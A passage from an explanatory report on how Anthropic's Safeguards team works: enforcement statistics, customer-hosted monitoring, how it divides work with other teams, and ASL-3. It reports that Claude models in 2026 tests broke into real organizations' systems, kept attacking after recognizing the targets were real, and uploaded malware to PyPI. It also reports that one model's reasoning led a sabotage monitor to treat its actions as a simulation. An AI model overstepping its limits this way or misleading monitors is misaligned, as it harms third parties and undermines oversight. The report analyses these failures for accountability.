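| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 4.2% | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans per 1,000 bans | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3.7 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods in the table, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become more willing to reverse a decision. The share of appeals that succeed isn't the error rate for all bans, because most people with banned accounts never appeal. Some may have known they broke the rules, and others may have given up on Claude or opened another account. The rates are also approximate, since an appeal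 can arrive in a later period than the ban.

Anthropic doesn't explain the rise in bans or break them down by reason. The cause could be more users, better detection or more people creating accounts in bulk. Not all the bans are for harmful use. In early 2025, Anthropic described them as a response to violations of the Usage Policy. By January 2026, it also listed violations of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions, so a ban could mean only that someone used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

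The number of bans measures how much enforcement Anthropic did. One spammer with 1,000 accounts can add 1,000 bans to the total, while a single ban might stop a serious attack. To estimate how much harm the bans prevented, Anthropic would need to know what the people behind the accounts would otherwise have done, and whether they came back or switched to another company's model.

The child safety figures have a similar problem. Anthropic reported 421 pieces of content to NCMEC in the second half of 2024 and 5,005 in the second half of 2025, then made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. The last figure counts reports rather than pieces of content, and the detection methods also changed. In early 2025, Anthropic described only hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprints of uploaded images with those of known abuse material. It later added classifiers that can find new material,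 and these produced 2,018 of the 2026 reports. Better detection can raise the total even if users don't upload more abuse material.

### Monitoring data in the customer's cloud

Investigators can only connect events over several weeks if someone has kept the data. Anthropic therefore began keeping data for 30 days, including data from business customers, starting with its Claude Fable 5 model. Many business customers, especially in regulated industries such as banking, found this hard to accept. In September 2026, Anthropic offered an alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

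With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a business can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems still analyze recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberweapons or the use of stolen passwords. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that customers still have to store data that Anthropic can monitor.

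Customers can also take over human review. The systems send their warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, so no Anthropic employee has to look at the data. This could work well for stolen passwords, since a bank's security team is better placed than Anthropic to know whether an unusual login came from one of its employees. It is less reassuring if the customer's own staff are responsible for the misuse. Anthropic hasn't explained when it would see a warning or act against the account. Its analysts could also lose some of the confirmed cases that help them correct classifiers and rules.

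Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes them as a "self-selected group of large buyers", so their approval is weak evidence of what smaller businesses want. Anthropic planned to phase in the system during the fall. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. If detection requires stored data, as Anthropic argues, this left a temporary gap in its monitoring.

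### Khlaaf's criticism

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, argues that since its first safety policy Anthropic has paid too much attention to possible future catastrophes and too little to the harm AI can do now, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Khlaaf also accuses Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it is "open for business". The comments are undated, but they probably concern the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company first published in September 2023 as a framework for managing potential catastrophic risks.

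The criticism is fair to that policy, whose stated purpose is to address catastrophic risk, but it fits Safeguards much less well. Anthropic's Acceptable Use Policy of the same month already covered fraud, child sexual exploitation and incitement to violence. Most of the team's publicly documented work also concerns present harm, including the child safety reports, the election tests and the advice on self-harm. But Anthropic doesn't publish how it divides staff or money between present and future risks, so the public record doesn't rule out that catastrophic risks get too large a share.

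Khlaaf has a stronger case on chatbot errors. Safeguards mostly looks for people who misuse Claude, and banning accounts does nothing for someone who asks an honest question and gets a wrong answer. Anthropic's voting banner and clearer cutoff date do help people who might otherwise rely on outdated information. But the Transparency Hub's enforcement page gives figures for bans, appeals and child safety reports, not for users harmed by Claude's mistakes.

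## How Safeguards divides work with Alignment, the Frontier Red Team and Societal Impacts

The Alignment team is mainly responsible for preventing Claude from doing harmful things that nobody asked for, since enforcing rules against users does little to stop them. Its researchers study whether models behave as Anthropic intends. Safeguards also shares work with the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of the models' capabilities, and with Societal Impacts, which studies how people use Claude and what effects it has.

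### What each team is for

Anthropic distinguishes Safeguards from Alignment most clearly in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. It defines Safeguards as "preventing dangerous use of our models", both through its products and inside the company. Alignment means ensuring the models don't cause harm on their own and that they follow Claude's Constitution, which describes the character and principles Anthropic wants Claude to have. For example, a criminal getting Claude to write malware is a Safeguards problem, while Claude breaking into a computer nobody told it to attack is an Alignment problem.

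These headings name areas of work, and the team with the same name may not do all the work in its area. Anthropic expects many of the goals to require departments to coordinate "across reporting lines". One goal, which Anthropic labels "cross-cutting" and which is due on 1 January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development at Anthropic and have AI search them for worrying behavior by "insiders (both human and AI)". The same records could contain evidence of an employee stealing a model or a model sabotaging its own training.

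Other goals are closer to the teams' ordinary work. Under Safeguards, Anthropic wants to have a system by 1 January 2027 that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. This would automate part of what threat investigators do now. Under Alignment, Anthropic planned in May 2026 to check its training data and Claude's behavior against the Constitution more systematically. It retired that goal on 19 October and is considering which alignment goals would be most effective. Alignment therefore currently has no goal with a target date.

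According to the teams' own pages, Alignment also develops Claude's persona and the training that makes Claude helpful, honest and harmless. The Frontier Red Team's stated mission is to produce evidence of emerging risks and prototype defenses against them. Anthropic says Societal Impacts works "closely with the Anthropic Policy and Safeguards teams". Safeguards employs researchers but isn't on Anthropic's list of research teams, possibly because the list links to each team's publications and most Safeguards staff run systems rather than publish research.

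This division of work is older than the name Safeguards. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, which is undated but was written in July 2023 or later, lists Alignment, Societal Impacts and Trust & Safety as separate teams. The person who led testing for national security risks was then about to launch a new research team, probably the one that became the Frontier Red Team.

### The Safeguards Research Team

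The Safeguards Research Team works on both misuse and misalignment. Anthropic announced it on the Alignment Science blog in 2025, after releasing Constitutional Classifiers. The team was to study how to make models resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), how to automate the search for such weaknesses, and how to monitor models "both for model misuse and misalignment". Mrinank Sharma led the team, which had nine other members. This is one of the few headcounts available for any part of Safeguards.

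Under this arrangement, Anthropic expected the researchers to learn quickly whether their methods worked in real products. It also expected them to help the wider organization decide which threats to prepare for and spot early signs that a model was misbehaving.

In the announcement, Anthropic described the team as working "in close collaboration with" the broader Safeguards organization, which could mean the team was outside Safeguards, but placed it inside in the March 2025 job posting. Anthropic didn't explain why one team should cover both problems, but the techniques overlap. A monitor that looks for stolen passwords in a model's activity can be useful whether a user ordered the theft or the model did it unprompted.

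Sharma announced the resignation on 9 February 2026, according to Kara's *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety* (2026). In a farewell letter, Sharma wrote of having "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. Kara sees the departure as a sign of growing government pressure on AI companies' safety work, while The Decoder puts more weight on Anthropic's need to raise money. The quoted line is too general to support one explanation over the other. The Decoder also calls Sharma's team "the group responsible for keeping AI models safe", a description much too broad for a research group of about ten people.

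Anthropic doesn't appear to have publicly named a successor, and it is unclear whether the team still exists in the same form. Safeguards Labs, which Anthropic called "a research arm" in April 2026, may have taken over some of the team's work, but the only evidence is the timing and the similar subject matter.

### Who did what after the July 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, Claude models caused the kind of harm that the roadmap assigns to Alignment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that models broke into the real systems of three organizations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but it did have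 access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company, but continued the attack.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it in less than an hour.
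- An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic had run the models without the protections associated with Safeguards, the classifiers and monitoring normally used on its products, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. It was relying instead on the isolation of the test environment and on Claude's safety training, and both failed.

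At first, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it published a fuller, harsher assessment. It had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and two alignment problems: the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic also regretted that in July it had made strong claims about Claude's beliefs using only what Claude wrote as evidence.

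Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) names several of the teams involved in fixing these problems, though some of the work began months before Anthropic discovered the incidents. The table separates what Anthropic has stated from what must be inferred.

| Work | Team | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company-wide hardening of Anthropic's defenses, from April | Security | Stated |
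| Rebuilding the system for training environments, in April | Environment quality and monitoring teams | Stated |
| Continuing to improve those environments | Alignment training and reinforcement learning teams | Stated |
| Assessing why the models behaved as they did | Alignment | Inferred, because the team's page features the report |
| Building a classifier that stops models escaping from tests | Unknown | Anthropic names no team |

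The August account doesn't name the Safeguards team. The new classifier resembles the team's work because it blocks a suspicious action in real time and alerts a person, but another team could have built it with the same techniques. Anthropic also temporarily moved some researchers to "safeguards and security", which could mean the team or just the type of work.

Even if Safeguards played little part in the response, its usual protections would probably have helped. Anthropic later found that the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the original incidents. Separate classifiers that check Claude's autonomous work in the coding tool Claude Code would have blocked two.

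A monitor meant mainly to catch sabotage did worse on the most serious incident. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. The monitor flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed that reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results. Monitoring for misalignment was one of the Safeguards Research Team's original subjects, but Anthropic hasn't said which team runs this monitor.

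Anthropic also looked for causes in how it had trained Mythos 5. It had trained two versions, one with a few exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that it couldn't finish a task, and one without. The second scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out those exercises a mistake. Decisions like this affect what Claude does before any classifier sees it, and Alignment is responsible for developing alignment training.

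### How capability tests lead to safeguards

The Responsible Scaling Policy connects the Frontier Red Team's research with the systems that Safeguards runs. Under the policy, Anthropic applies stricter protections to models with more dangerous capabilities. The stricter standard now in use is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic, it covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to cause a catastrophe.

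The Frontier Red Team's mission is to find out whether models have critical, advanced capabilities, according to *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, an undated post by Heaton, a member of the team. One group of jobs in the post is for "RSP Evaluations", the tests connected with the scaling policy.

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) reported that models were approaching, and sometimes exceeding, undergraduate-level skill in cybersecurity and expert-level knowledge in parts of biology. Anthropic still judged that the models did not substantially increase national security risks. Two months later, it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.

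ASL-3 turns a finding about capabilities into several kinds of work:

1. Classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers block dangerous requests and answers.
2. Trusted users can get exemptions, for example if their legitimate research would otherwise trigger the classifiers.
3. Anthropic keeps looking for new jailbreaks through its own tests, rewards for outsiders who find them, and threat intelligence.
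4. Security controls make it harder to steal the model itself.

Safeguards builds and runs classifiers and employs the threat investigators, so the first and third items are largely its work. The fourth fits the roadmap's definition of Security. The Frontier Red Team tests capabilities and Safeguards runs protections. Both roles are well documented, but the exact handover between them is an inference. Dave Orr's recruiting post about "dangerous capability mitigations", written soon after the activation, supports the idea that Safeguards took on much of the resulting work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the roadmap's goal for improving its internal testing of safeguards.

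Safeguards' workload also depends on where Anthropic sets its thresholds. The threshold for new kinds of weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic changed this to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. It concluded that its models may give such groups significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The October roadmap still used the older wording, and in it Anthropic promised to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models once they met that threshold. The same test result could therefore create more work for Safeguards under the older wording than under the new one. It isn't clear which team had the final say on the change.

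The Frontier Red Team also builds defenses, but many are for people outside Anthropic, such as a scanner that Anthropic offers to open-source projects to find weaknesses in their software. Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, copied in May 2026, describes a job developing AI agents that can detect and disrupt hostile ones. Such agents might eventually be useful to Safeguards, but the posting puts more emphasis on informing policymakers and protecting the wider world.

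### Clio and Societal Impacts

Societal Impacts and Safeguards have used the same tool for different purposes. *Clio*, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, began as a way to study what people do with Claude without reading their conversations. Claude extracts basic information from each conversation, such as its topic and language. The tool then groups similar conversations, and Claude gives each group a title and summary, which should leave out private details. Analysts see a group only if it includes enough users or conversations, which makes it harder to identify anyone.

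Researchers used this version to analyze a million conversations on Claude.ai. More than 10% were about developing websites and mobile apps, and more than 7% were about teaching and learning. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups design studies using the tool, giving them aggregate data rather than individual conversations.

The safety version let authorized Trust and Safety staff trace a group with a title like "incite hateful behavior" to the accounts involved, review them and take action. Anthropic restricted this access to people who needed it for safety work. At the time, it also didn't let Clio's results trigger bans or other penalties automatically, because the tool could make mistakes.

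In late September 2024, Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that used similarly structured prompts to write spam meant to manipulate search results. No single conversation broke the Usage Policy, but the coordinated activity did, so Anthropic removed the accounts. It also used Clio to find people trying to resell access to Claude without permission.

Clio also helped the team check its classifiers. Clio and the classifiers broadly agreed on which groups of conversations were concerning, with a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Staff used the disagreements to find possible mistakes by the classifiers.

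The relationship between the two teams is better documented for Clio than for most of their other work. Anthropic invited people who wanted to work on Clio to apply to Societal Impacts, while Trust and Safety staff used it for enforcement. It is less clear how Safeguards uses the tool today, or whether the name Anthropic Insights also covers the version that can identify accounts.

### The Anthropic Institute and reporting lines

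Anthropic has since placed the Frontier Red Team and Societal Impacts in the Anthropic Institute, a new organization created to study the effects of powerful AI and tell the public what it learns. The Institute also includes Economic Research and is led by co-founder Jack Clark. The announcement is undated, but Anthropic was advertising for an Institute communications lead by 4 April 2026.

Two job postings conflict with this. The May copy of the Frontier Red Team's autonomy posting and Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* both place the team "within Anthropic's Policy organization". In the Institute's announcement, Public Policy is a separate organization under Sarah Heck. Most likely, the team used to belong to Policy and recruiters hadn't updated the text.

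| Team | Probable place | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Red Team | Anthropic Institute | Stated in the announcement, but two postings place it in Policy |
| Societal Impacts | Anthropic Institute | Stated in the announcement |
| Safeguards | Outside the Institute | Inferred, because the announcement doesn't include it |
| Alignment | Outside the Institute and separate from Safeguards | Inferred from the announcement and the team pages |
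| Safeguards Research Team | Within Safeguards | Stated in March 2025, unclear since Sharma left |

If this is right, the Frontier Red Team's tests and the protections that follow from them come from different departments. That was probably also true before the Institute existed, when the red team was in Policy.

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its planned stock market listing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally has the power to elect directors who will form a majority of the board. The trust is meant to be an independent body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trustees and the board receive the full roadmap, including the parts Anthropic removes from the public version, so they can follow progress on the Safeguards goals. The team pages and job postings don't name the person Dave Orr reports to, so they leave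 the reporting line between the board and the team incomplete.
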